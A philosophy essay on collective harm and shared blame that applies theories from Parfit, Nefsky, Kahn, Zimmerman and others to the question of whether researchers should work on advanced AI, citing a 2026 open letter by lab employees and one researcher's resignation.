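In the first row, the project is certain to go ahead, so the researcher has no reason of this kind to stay out. In the second, the outcome is open, and both accounts give her a reason. They disagree about the third. The danger may fail to arise because there are too few researchers, or it may arise because there are enough, so both of Nefsky's conditions hold. But she can't be pivotal however parliament votes. Her position is much the same as in the first row, and it is hard to see why uncertainty about a vote she doesn't influence should give her a reason to stay out.

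Asker argues that the account also fails by standards implicit in Nefsky's criticisms of other theories. These standards include giving people a reason that minor pleasure or convenience would not outweigh, and doing so in all the cases that concern us.

Nefsky treats inevitable harms as a separate problem, the one George faces when another chemist is sure to take the weapons job. She doesn't claim that people may do as they like in such cases, and she even finds it intuitive that the last torturer has some reason not to turn the dial when the victim will suffer the full harm anyway. Her account therefore leaves open whether a researcher should join a project that is certain to succeed.

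### Acts that depend on the harm

Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, also looks for a reason not to act that applies even when the act makes no difference. He rejects a general rule against complicity because almost every purchase would break it. Nearly all goods travel by lorry or ship, and the oil companies that supply the fuel routinely do serious wrongs. He proposes instead that the more essential the harm is to an act, the stronger the reason not to do it.

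He asks us to imagine two skin creams. The makers of one kill innocent people to extract an ingredient they can't get any other way, and each death provides enough for about 100,000 bottles. The other is an ordinary cream that works almost as well, but its factories use more fuel and materials, and misconduct by their suppliers does just as much harm per bottle. Suppose that buying a bottle of either has no effect on how many people suffer. Budolfson thinks that a person who needs treatment must still choose the ordinary cream, because it could be made without harming anyone. Similarly, buying avocados from a supply chain controlled by murderous criminals need not be seriously wrong, since avocados can be grown without criminals, but it would be different if the trees grew only when watered with human blood.

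He measures how essential a harm is by asking how different the world would have to be for the same act to succeed without that harm. Applied to AI, this measure would distinguish a project that is dangerous only because firms skip safety tests they could easily run from a project whose product works only by permanently taking decisions away from people. Even a worker the project didn't need would have a much stronger reason to refuse to work on the second kind.

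Budolfson suggests discounting an act's "footprint", the average harm done by acts of its type, according to how inessential the harm is. In the running case, the footprint is 80,000 expected victims. The discounted figure would be 72,000 if the harm were 90% essential and 8,000 if it were 10% essential. These percentages are invented, and Budolfson gives no scale for choosing them. Because the footprint is an average, it also has the faults of dividing harm by the number of contributors.

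His cases do support the idea that some products are worse to buy than others that cause equal harm. But they mostly concern consumers who use something after the damage is done, whereas a researcher is contributing to a harm that hasn't happened yet. If firms could easily run the tests but never will, the fact that the danger is inessential doesn't make the people at risk any safer.

### What a group ought to do

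Perhaps the group has an obligation that no member has alone. A case from Donald Regan, which Parfit discusses in his 1988 draft, seems to show this. Ruth and Omar can't communicate, and each must choose between A and B. Regan labels the outcomes "best", "second-best" and "bad", but we can replace these labels with numbers of lives saved.

| | Omar does A | Omar does B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth does A** | 60 | 0 |
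| **Ruth does B** | 0 | 100 |

Suppose both do A. Each has then done the best they could, given what the other did, since switching alone would have saved nobody. By the usual consequentialist standard, both acted rightly, yet together they saved 60 people when they could have saved 100. Regan concluded that the standard is flawed, because everyone can meet it and still fail to produce the best outcome.

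Telling each person to do her part in the best plan doesn't solve the problem, because Ruth would then do B even if she knew that Omar was going to do A, and everyone would die. Regan wanted a theory that would produce the best possible result however many people followed it. His theory was extremely complicated and, by his own admission, only partly successful.

Parfit thinks no new theory of individual duty is needed. He draws on "Group Morality", a paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who points out that the pair could both do B, an option neither had alone. Omar's choice is part of Ruth's circumstances when she asks what she should do, but neither choice is part of the circumstances when they ask what they should do together. So, like the two shooters, they acted objectively wrongly together, although neither did so alone.

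In practice, each should estimate what the other will do. If Ruth thinks there is a probability p that Omar will do B, she expects to save 100p people by doing B and 60(1 − p) by doing A. B is better whenever p is greater than

60 ÷ 160 = 0.375.

Even if she has no idea what he will do and treats his options as equally likely, choosing B saves 50 people in expectation, while choosing A saves 30. She can usually do better than guess what he will do, because they both want the best outcome and B is the obvious choice for both.

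The obvious choice doesn't always lead to the best outcome. In another of Parfit's examples, two people save nine lives if they both choose A, ten if they both choose B, ten if they both choose C, and none otherwise. They should probably choose A, since nothing distinguishes B from C.

This works for two people with the same aim and information, but it helps much less with 10,000 researchers who disagree about the risk and have careers to protect. They may act wrongly as a group, but each can still correctly predict that the others will carry on.

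Garrett Cullity tries to derive the individual's obligation from the group's by appealing to fairness. If a group ought to prevent some harm and others are already working to prevent it, someone who leaves the work to them isn't doing her fair share. Glover had objected to a similar argument about voting. If two of eight people refuse to help push a car uphill, the other six have to push harder, but voters don't have to do more when someone else stays at home.

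Nefsky thinks the problem is more basic. She imagines an adult called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old and can't make the pushing any faster or easier. His pushing wouldn't contribute to the work, so it couldn't be his fair share of it. If he could do something useful instead, fairness might require that. Similarly, a researcher whose resignation would achieve nothing might still owe something, such as money or public support, to colleagues who are giving up their careers to reduce the danger. But Cullity's argument applies only once others have started, so it can't explain why anyone should go first.

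### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Parfit tells each person to treat the choices of others as part of her circumstances. Some people think this is a mistake when the others are very like her. If 10,000 researchers have the same evidence and values and reason in the same way, they will all reach the same decision. Each researcher can therefore expect the others to decide as she does, whether she leaves or stays. She is in effect choosing for everyone, between 800 million expected victims and none. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

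People's choices can be correlated even if no one influences anyone else. Two copies of a computer program will give the same answer to the same question even if they run in different countries. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a correlation should affect a person's decision. According to causal decision theory, only the effects of her act count, and her private decision has no effect on her colleagues. According to evidential decision theory, she should compare what she would expect to happen if she left and if she stayed, treating her own decision as evidence about theirs.

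On the evidential approach, a lot depends on how many people decide as she does. The table assumes that everyone else takes part and that nobody replaces those who leave.

| People who leave if she does, including her | Expected victims averted if each adds the same risk | Expected victims averted if the danger needs 6,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 200 | 16 million | 0 |
| 4,000 | 320 million | 0 |
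| 4,001 | 320 million | 800 million |
| 10,000 | 800 million | 800 million |

The correlation can matter even if it is imperfect. Suppose each person adds the same risk, and her leaving is evidence that each of the other 9,999 is one percentage point more likely to leave than if she stayed. If she leaves, she should then expect about 100 more of the others to leave too, which would reduce the expected number of victims by about 8 million instead of 80,000.

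The obvious objection is that many of the others don't reason as she does. Some have never asked whether they should leave. Others think the risk is one in a thousand or that their own work reduces it, and some need the salary whatever the risk. Anyone who wonders whether she is choosing for 10,000 people is already unusual, so her decision is weak evidence of what her colleagues will do. If the argument would persuade only 200 people, their leaving does nothing when the danger requires 6,000. It could even do harm, since replacing each of them with someone who added 20% more risk would mean 3.2 million more expected victims.

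Relying on correlated choice is different from asking "What if everyone did that?", which can be dangerous. Budolfson imagines an enormous stampede that will injure and kill more and more people unless everyone stops. There is virtually no chance that everyone will stop, and anyone who stops alone will almost certainly be trampled without helping anyone. A person who acts as she would want everyone to act will stop anyway. If she relies on correlated choice instead, she has to estimate how many others would stop with her, and she should keep running if hardly any would.

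### Duties to organise and to hold back

In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) looks for duties that would work even though some people will ignore them. A ban on every kind of act that sometimes adds up to serious harm would be far too strict, because it would stop someone from walking alone in a wilderness merely because thousands of walkers would ruin it. Kahn therefore starts from Nefsky's condition that people should hold back when their acts could help to cause a serious harm that is likely but not yet certain, and enough restraint could prevent it.

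Kahn tests her rule on a case in which 20 people release one chemical into a lake, 30 release another and 40 release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three produces a gas that kills six people. Parfit's smallest-group principle would require only the 20 to stop, whereas Kahn's rule applies to all 90. She prefers her rule because it treats similar contributors alike and because Parfit's fails if even one of the 20 disobeys.

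Suppose that each person under a duty obeys it with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. If only the 20 have the duty, the chance that at least one of them disobeys and the gas forms is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If all 90 people have the rule, the gas forms only if at least one person in each of the three groups disobeys. The probability of that is about 44%, which is an improvement but still a poor result for a rule that nearly everyone obeys.

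Kahn therefore thinks the main long-term duty is to organise. An effective government could ban the chemicals, punish violations, compensate those who lose out, and assure everyone that others are complying. Where no authority does this, people should work with others to create one or reform an existing one. This might mean joining a political party, petitioning a government or founding a new organisation. People can't know all the steps in advance, because what each should do next depends on how others respond. Kahn leaves open whether these duties fall on contributors, on those who benefit, on those best able to help, or on everyone.

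The duty of restraint applies in emergencies, when serious harm is close and a political solution would come too late. People with strong reasons to continue may be exempt, provided there are not too many of them. Once good institutions are in place, people no longer have a separate duty of restraint. They should instead obey the rules and check that the institutions are doing their job.

The duty to hold back and the duty to organise can require different things of a researcher. If she resigns quietly, she has held back but not organised. If she is certain that her colleagues will carry on without her, Nefsky's condition gives her no reason to leave, but organising may change what they do. A campaign for regulation could also reach rival firms that share no plan with hers.

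Her part in such a campaign might make no difference either, so she still has to estimate its chances. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an equally dangerous researcher would replace her. Leaving then averts 800 expected victims. If the campaign succeeds, it will halve the 10% risk, which would avert 400 million. Joining it does more good than resigning if the chance that her help decides the result is greater than

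800 ÷ 400,000,000 = 1 in 500,000.

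## Whether each contributor can be wholly to blame

Several philosophers reject the assumption that every disaster comes with a fixed amount of blame, so that each extra person at fault leaves less for the others. A researcher relies on this assumption if she accepts that she should have refused the work but thinks she deserves only a little of the blame because 9,999 other people did it too.

### Another assassin

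Suppose an assassin shoots a man dead. Now suppose that, without the assassin's knowledge, a stranger fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill the man. The assassin has the same intention and takes the same shot, and his bullet does the same damage. It is hard to see why the stranger should make him any less guilty. A third gunman wouldn't make the other two less guilty either.

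In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that the word "share" is misleading. When friends share a pie, more guests mean smaller slices, so talk of sharing responsibility suggests that "there is just so much responsibility to go around". Zimmerman denied that anyone's responsibility shrinks simply because other people are responsible too. We can test this by replacing the stranger with something that can't be guilty, such as a loaded gun that falls off a shelf and fires. The assassin seems no more responsible for the death than when a person fired the other bullet, so the stranger's guilt wasn't reducing the assassin's.

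An essay from Indiana University makes a similar case using Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which villagers stone a neighbour to death. If the village's roughly 300 people divided the blame equally, each would bear only 1/300 of it, and the essay objects that nobody would then be guilty of murder. A killer could then reduce his guilt to almost nothing by recruiting a million helpers to each drop a grain of sand into the pit where his rival is trapped. The essay concludes that everyone who knowingly takes part is fully responsible. Each participant relies on the others much as a gunman relies on the mechanism of his gun, and nobody thinks the gun's contribution makes the gunman less guilty.

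The essay treats overdetermined outcomes the same way. If half the villagers would have been enough to kill the victim, no single villager's stones were necessary. But if that excused one of them, it would excuse them all, and any gang could escape blame by recruiting one more member than it needed.

The complaint that dividing the blame makes the crime disappear is weaker than it sounds, since 300 shares of 1/300 still add up to one murder. The recruiting argument is better, because nobody should be able to reduce his guilt for a killing by persuading more people to join in.

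### Fully responsible and solely responsible

Much of the resistance to "all of it" comes from an ambiguity in "wholly responsible", which can mean either fully or solely responsible. When a politician says that an enemy is wholly responsible for a war, listeners usually take her to mean solely, so that nobody else is responsible. But a person is fully responsible for an outcome if she is as responsible as she would have been had she brought it about alone, and this can be true of several people at once.

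Two people can both be fully responsible for the same death, just as two people can each be fully a child's parent, though they can't both be solely responsible for it. Likewise, 10,000 researchers can each be fully responsible for 8 billion victims. Together they are still responsible for 8 billion victims, not 80 trillion, because the victims are the same people in each case.

A researcher choosing between jobs also cannot use full responsibility to measure how much difference she would make. She may be fully responsible for a catastrophe that she had almost no chance of preventing, and the good she could do elsewhere still depends on the difference she would make there.

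The law has a practical version of the distinction. Suppose two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian. Her losses total $300,000, and nobody can say which driver caused which injury. Where joint and several liability applies, she can recover the whole $300,000 from either driver, though she can't collect it twice. If she sues only one, he can then ask the other to contribute, perhaps $100,000 if the other was less at fault. If the other driver is bankrupt, the one who paid bears the loss instead of the pedestrian. The court holds the driver she sued liable for the whole harm without finding that he was its only cause.

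This rule mainly determines who bears the loss when a wrongdoer can't pay, so it doesn't show that each driver deserves full blame. Many American states have restricted it, partly because it can leave someone with a small share of the fault paying nearly everything. Criminal punishment is a closer parallel to blame. A judge who would give a lone murderer 20 years doesn't give two people who commit a murder together ten years each.

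### How people rate responsibility

Ordinary judgments don't consistently support either view. *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship* summarises experiments, published by the psychologists Teigen and Brun in 2011, in which participants rated how responsible each of several people was for a joint outcome. Ratings for two people tended to add up to 100%, so giving more to one meant giving less to the other. With more than two people, the ratings could add up to more than 100%. For example, four people rated at 50% each would have 200% between them, whereas dividing responsibility equally would give them 25% each.

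The form of the question also matters. In a 2002 study by Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco, people divided responsibility again when they had to distribute a limited number of "responsibility points". This method can't test whether people treat responsibility as a fixed sum, because it requires them to do so. The people in these studies were partners or team members working towards a common aim, which is quite different from knowingly adding to a danger.

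Participants divided blame most readily between two people, which is awkward for Zimmerman because philosophers usually use cases with two assassins to argue against division. Larger numbers can also make people more lenient. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Sara Bernstein imagines 100 assassins who each press a button, though any one press would launch a fatal missile. She reports that many people feel the number of assassins lessens each one's responsibility.

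Some therapists ask a client who feels crushing guilt about an event to draw a pie chart of everyone responsible for it, so that her own slice looks smaller. The exercise may help a client who has forgotten that other people were involved. But if she did something terrible, their involvement doesn't make what she did less terrible.

### The clerk and the planner

Holding everyone fully responsible sounds absurd when people did very different things. If a chief planner organises a mass killing and a minor clerk stamps some of the forms, it would be unjust to blame them equally.

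Even if blame isn't divided among contributors, some can deserve more than others. The planner might deserve as much blame as anyone can, and the clerk a tenth as much. On Zimmerman's view, the planner's guilt doesn't reduce the clerk's blame. If the planner turned out to have been insane, and so not to blame for anything, the clerk wouldn't become more blameworthy.

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) contrasts deciders, who choose a goal, with implementers, who carry it out. The decider is more to blame because he has the beliefs, desires and intentions that people usually look for when they assign blame. The implementer also has some relevant thoughts, since he works out when, where and how to act. He causes the outcome more directly, but that doesn't make him the most to blame.

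Perhaps the planner contributes more. Under a principle Bernstein calls Proportionality, a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to her actual causal contribution. That contribution is hard to measure. Bernstein compares two cases. In the first, two assassins shoot an ordinary victim, and either bullet would have killed him. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit him. In both cases, neither assassin knows about the other or about how hardy the victim is.

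One can argue that the assassins contribute more when the victim is ordinary, because each bullet is enough to kill him. One can also argue that they contribute more when he is hardy, because either could have saved him by not shooting. Bernstein supports the second reading with a case in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at innocent children. If four press and one refuses, the one who refuses is the hero, since he alone prevents the launch. Bernstein thinks the idea of causal contribution is indeterminate between the two readings.

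The philosopher Alex Kaiserman favours the view that each assassin contributes more when his bullet is enough by itself to kill. He compares causing an effect with surrounding a tree, as Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. On this account, each assassin is fully responsible for the ordinary victim's death but only partly responsible for the hardy victim's. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, in *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, also defend proportionality and measure a contribution by how close it comes to being sufficient.

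The choice of reading changes the results of the running case completely.

| Researchers the danger needs | How close one researcher's work is to being enough | How close it is to being necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| 6,000 | 1/6,000 | 1/4,001 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1 |

(All 10,000 take part. The middle column assumes that the members of any group just large enough to create the danger contribute equally, and the last column uses Chockler and Halpern's formula.)

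If the danger needs 6,000 people, hiring another thousand leaves each person's closeness to sufficiency at 1/6,000 but cuts the last figure to 1/5,001. Closeness to sufficiency therefore fits the view that an extra assassin doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. But when the danger needs all 10,000 researchers, it gives each of them only a ten-thousandth, even though any one of them could have prevented the catastrophe by staying at home.

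Zimmerman would reject the low figures in the middle column. Even a lone assassin's bullet kills only if other conditions hold, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and he saw no reason to treat another person's shot differently. The usual reply is that a missing vest is part of the background, while another shot is a separate cause. This seems right about what caused the death, but it matters less for blame. Both pairs of assassins made the same choice with the same beliefs, and the victim's secret hardiness was beyond their control, so if it affects their guilt, it does so by luck. Bernstein accepts this consequence of Proportionality and calls it proportionality luck. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that blame can't depend on luck should conclude that the assassins are equally blameworthy, whatever their causal contributions.

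### Grading blame without dividing the cause

Baron and colleagues think that causation doesn't come in degrees. They use their own article as an example, imagining that one author had the idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Asking who contributed most has no useful answer until it's clear what is being measured. The one who had the idea may deserve the most gratitude, because the article might not exist without her. But the others may also expect her to do the revisions, because she did so little of the work.

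Blame can depend directly on how much loss people cause or how negligent they are. Suppose one director of a bankrupt company lost $1 million through mild carelessness of a kind that many directors get away with, and another lost $100,000 by taking out unauthorised loans. The first caused more of the losses, but the second was far more negligent. Baron and colleagues would compare the losses or the negligence, whichever matters for the purpose, without asking which director was more of a cause of the bankruptcy. Carolina Sartorio questions degrees of causation in *More of a Cause?*, using the example of three people who each release ten litres of toxic liquid near a lake. All of the first person's liquid reaches the water, all of the second person's evaporates, and only a drop of the third person's gets in. We can say that the first caused more pollution than the third without saying that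 he caused the same pollution to a greater degree.

This makes it easier to compare the clerk with the planner. The planner made more of the decisions, knew more about their purpose and had more power to stop the killing. But a clerk who knew everything, approved of it and could have transferred the next day would deserve far more blame than his job title suggests.

On some views, blame depends only on what the person intended, what she knew or should have known, and what refusing would have cost her. Formal accounts can also include the cost of refusing. Friedenberg and Halpern's formula for a group's blame has a counterpart for one person, which multiplies the amount by which she expects her act to raise the probability of the outcome by (N − c)/N, where c is the cost of refusing and N sets how much weight that cost gets. Suppose two researchers each believe that joining adds 1 in 100,000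 to the risk, and let N be 100. Refusing would cost the first researcher 10, while the second would lose her right to live in the country, a cost of 80. The first researcher's degree of blame is 0.00001 × 90/100 = 0.000009 and the second's is 0.00001 × 20/100 = 0.000002, so the first is four and a half times as blameworthy.

This formula still includes the effect a researcher expects to have, so she bears no blame under it if she is justifiably certain that her work isn't needed. She can still be blamed on a view that considers only her intentions, what she knew and what she would lose by refusing, but anyone who holds that view must explain what was wrong with her intentions. Wanting to earn a living at a laboratory is much less sinister than wanting to kill someone, and the fact that both outcomes were overdetermined doesn't by itself make her as guilty as the assassin.

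### Defensive force against the torturers

Another test of whether a small part protects a person from full responsibility is what others may do to stop him. Philosophers call someone liable to defensive harm if harming him to avert a threat wouldn't wrong him. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that a person who would harm a great many people, each only very slightly, can be liable to lethal force in one context and not in another, and that the possible behaviour of others is part of that context.

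Jeff McMahan's *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors* helps explain why context matters. McMahan writes that a person who can avoid a painful pinch only by killing the pincher must put up with the pinch, because killing him would be out of proportion to the harm. McMahan also thinks liability differs from desert, because nobody is liable to a harm that would achieve nothing.

McMahan imagines a thousand culpable killers who attack the same innocent person one after another. Killing one would give her only another second or two of terror, but killing all thousand would save her life. Most people would probably allow her to kill them all. But if she could kill only one, McMahan thinks she would wrong him by killing him, since she would die anyway. So whether any one killer is liable to be killed seems to depend on what happens to the other 999.

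Suppose a guard discovers the thousand Harmless Torturers at work and can stop them only by killing them. If he can kill just one, each victim will suffer 999 turns instead of 1,000. If he can kill them all, he will spare a thousand people severe pain. If 999 have already gone home, killing the last torturer would prevent only one unnoticeable turn on each machine. Someone who adds up pain across victims might still think that killing proportionate, because the turns together amount to one full torture, but someone who considers each victim's pain separately will see a thousand harms smaller than a pinch. The torturer presses the same button with the same motive in each case, so these differences in his liability to be killed can't be differences in how much blame he deserves.

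McMahan's argument is further complicated when the killers are barely responsible, like careful drivers who through bad luck are about to run someone over. It may be permissible to kill one such driver to save an innocent person, but McMahan finds it implausible that this person could permissibly kill a thousand of them, one after another, to save herself. The philosopher David Rodin suggests that each driver is liable but that killing so many would be too great an evil. McMahan doubts that each is liable. On either account, whether a driver would be liable alone doesn't settle what others may do when there are a thousand drivers.

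Some philosophers have hoped that small causal contributions could explain why armies may not target civilians who vote for an unjust war or make munitions for it. Beebee and Kaiserman, in *Causal Contribution in War*, doubt that this will work, because the size of a contribution depends on other causes, including back-up causes that were never used, as Justice Everywhere's *Introduction* to the debate explains. A munitions worker's protection would then vary with how easily her factory could replace her. In 2018, Victor Tadros examined several ways of tying liability to the size of a contribution and was also mostly sceptical of them. Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, denies that a person must be causally responsible for a threat to be liable.

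An AI researcher can deserve serious blame for her contribution without being a legitimate target for any violence. Attacking one of 10,000 people would leave nearly all of the danger in place, and perhaps all of it if somebody took her job. Governments and colleagues also have peaceful ways to stop the work.

### Blaming the organisation

Sometimes a group does great harm and no member seems to deserve much blame. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found many failures of design, monitoring and safety procedure. Prosecutors charged seven employees of the operating company with manslaughter, but the cases collapsed. The cases depended on whether the danger should have been obvious to the defendants. The company's poor communications helped their defence, because nobody could prove they had heard about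 earlier sailings with the doors open.

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the case to argue that organisations themselves can be responsible. Blaming the company has practical advantages, since it can pay compensation and change its procedures. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains, some critics deny that a group can be a moral agent apart from its members, and others think collective blame is unfair to individuals. Blaming the whole company may shield a negligent manager and tarnish a cleaner who did nothing wrong. People who see a company as having more of a mind of its own also tend to see its members as having less.

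We can often find individuals to blame by looking at earlier choices. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when he hits someone, but he had control when he started drinking. A doctor who skipped a training session on a dangerous drug can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't know the risk. Similarly, managers who failed to set up a system for reporting open doors may be to blame for a disaster they couldn't foresee on the day. People who act through organisations can do more harm than they could alone, so we have reason to expect more care from them.

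Suppose ten teams at a laboratory each test their own part of an AI system and find it safe, but the parts are dangerous together and nobody has tested the whole. The testers may be blameless, but a director who knew that the parts would interact and assigned nobody to check is to blame. If blame isn't a fixed sum, we can blame the laboratory as well without blaming her any less or assigning any blame to the testers.

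The running case is harder when the researchers work for rival firms, because the 10,000 don't form an organisation that anyone could blame. But several people can each be to blame for an outcome without forming a group agent, as with the assassin and the stranger. If all the researchers had taken reasonable care and had no reason to expect the danger, there might be nobody to blame for the catastrophe, however large.

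## Applying the rules to people who build advanced AI

In July 2026, Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith all worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and signed a letter about the dangers of the race to build more powerful AI. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had joined eight months earlier, although he thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. Hubinger leads research there on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Coxon helped train the models and resigned in September. All three think the danger is grave, but they differed on whether to take part in the work.

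### What the insiders say

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces its full text. The signers write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that AI will then improve faster than anyone can understand or control, and they say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. On 29 July, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signers, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

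Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

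Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" and added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that more senior employees are more concerned.

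The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and it is close to the invented 10% in the running case only by coincidence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes experts as split between those who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. If 10,000 researchers contribute equally, each one's share ranges from 16,000 expected victims at 2% to more than 720,000 above 90%. Even the lowest estimate matters for blame, because people who publicly warn of such a risk can't later say they were unaware of it.

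### Three structures at once

Much of the work at an AI company speeds up progress slightly. Willison mentions that OpenAI used one of its own models, Sol, to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, and most individual contributions are far smaller than that. Each still takes away a little of the time left to prepare, and these losses add up, so "nobody would notice if mine were missing" is no better an excuse here than it is for the commuter. Time seems to be short. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, commented on the letter that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and will at some point need longer.

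There may also be a threshold where AI becomes good enough at creating better AI, a point that Leo Gao of OpenAI compares to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Several teams seem close to it, so a researcher can say the field would reach it without her. This excuse requires her to know that the field will pass the threshold by a wide margin, and the letter's signers stress how hard it is to predict what automated research will do.

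Rivals are also ready to continue if one company stops. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might all be safer if they slowed down together, though each risks defeat if it slows alone. American companies and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China. "Someone else will do it" can therefore mean another applicant, another company or another country, and the excuse needs separate evidence for each. Sometimes there is such evidence. When Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War over military uses of AI, OpenAI and Google were soon reportedly negotiating to take it up, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

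People can easily use all these excuses together, but some of them conflict. A researcher who says her company must win because its rivals are reckless thinks it matters a great deal who wins, so she can't also say her work changes nothing because the result will be the same whoever does it. The staff of every company can also tell themselves that theirs is the most careful, but at most one company's staff can be right. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped justify pushing ahead.

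### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith gave an unusually candid version of the argument from rivals in November 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character and values. He wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who chose to work there should face this. He thought no company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

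He also thought that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, didn't justify building it while people knew so little about doing it safely. He saw only one viable justification, which was that someone else might build it anyway. He noted that people can abuse this justification too, for instance if they mostly want to take part in something exciting.

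The argument works only if a company's participation leads to a better result than leaving the field to its rivals. Carlsmith believed, without great confidence, that this was true of Anthropic. A leading company can do alignment research on the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and support good regulation. He also felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic. But he warned that this thought experiment can mislead, because one has to imagine what all of Anthropic's employees would do instead, and some of the safety researchers it has attracted might be more useful elsewhere.

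He wrote that, to a first approximation, an employee should expect to help her employer move further in whatever direction it is already going. Suppose the 10,000 researchers work at ten equal companies, and one company's work adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, or 80 million expected deaths. An employee who makes the whole company a thousandth more effective then adds 80,000 expected deaths. If she is a safety researcher whose own project lowers the risk by 1.5 in 100,000, the project saves 120,000 lives in expectation, so on balance she saves 40,000. If the project lowers the risk by only 0.5 in 100,000, she adds 40,000 expected deaths on balance.

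So whether the company does more harm than good isn't decisive, as Carlsmith also concluded. The weak point is that she has to estimate the value of her own project while the company is paying her to work on it. Carlsmith acknowledged this conflict of interest and planned to accept shares in Anthropic anyway, at least at first, partly because he could donate some of the money. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

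Carlsmith also considered the objection that Anthropic should do what it would want every company in the race to do. He replied that some of the others seem determined to push ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic wouldn't in effect be choosing for them. That is a good reply about those companies, but a weaker one about the hundreds of colleagues who signed the same letter he did, since their reasoning is probably much closer to his own.

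### People who aren't equally placed

The people who build AI do very different jobs, though the running case treats all the researchers alike. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the letter appeared, when it had 1,134 named or anonymous entries. The signatories included pretraining researchers, chief scientists, a network engineer, a recruiter, a labour economist and someone who sells Claude to the public sector.

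A pretraining researcher such as Coxon most closely resembles the researcher in the running case, because her work directly makes the models more capable. A safety researcher may lower the risk, but she may also raise it if her work makes a dangerous product easier to sell or reassures colleagues who would otherwise have objected.

An infrastructure engineer affects the risk mostly through other people's work, so counting only the engineer's own research would put their contribution at zero. If 50 engineers make 1,000 researchers 10% more productive, they have in effect added 100 researchers. If each of those would add 80,000 expected victims, the engineers account for 8 million, or 160,000 each, which is twice the figure for an ordinary researcher.

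A chief executive can change what thousands of people do, but if he stops, rivals can continue the work, just as a replacement can take over from an employee. If the closest competitor is a month behind, stopping his own company's research delays the most advanced models by about a month. He could achieve more by persuading the competitor to stop too, which very few of his employees are in a position to try.

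Investors supply money, which is easy to replace. If a shareholder sells her shares in a large company, someone else buys them and the company carries on. Someone who funds a new laboratory that nobody else would back has much more effect. It would be hard to condemn all investors in AI, because there are so many of them. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so many people with pensions are probably among them.

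Users are in the same position as Kagan's customers at the meat counter. Suppose that the risk rises in proportion to the industry's revenue, and that revenue of $100 billion goes with the 800 million expected victims. A customer who spends $200 then accounts for

200 ÷ 100,000,000,000 × 800,000,000 = 1.6 expected victims.

These numbers are invented, and the true figure is probably much lower, because investors would make up for much of the lost revenue.

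Real headcounts change the equal shares too. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, used LinkedIn to estimate that 5,567 people were at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind on the day the letter appeared, for a total of 26,259. These counts include lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers. The table divides the 800 million expected victims in several ways.

| Who counts | Number of people | Equal share |
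|---|---|---|
| All staff of the three companies | 26,259 | about 30,500 |
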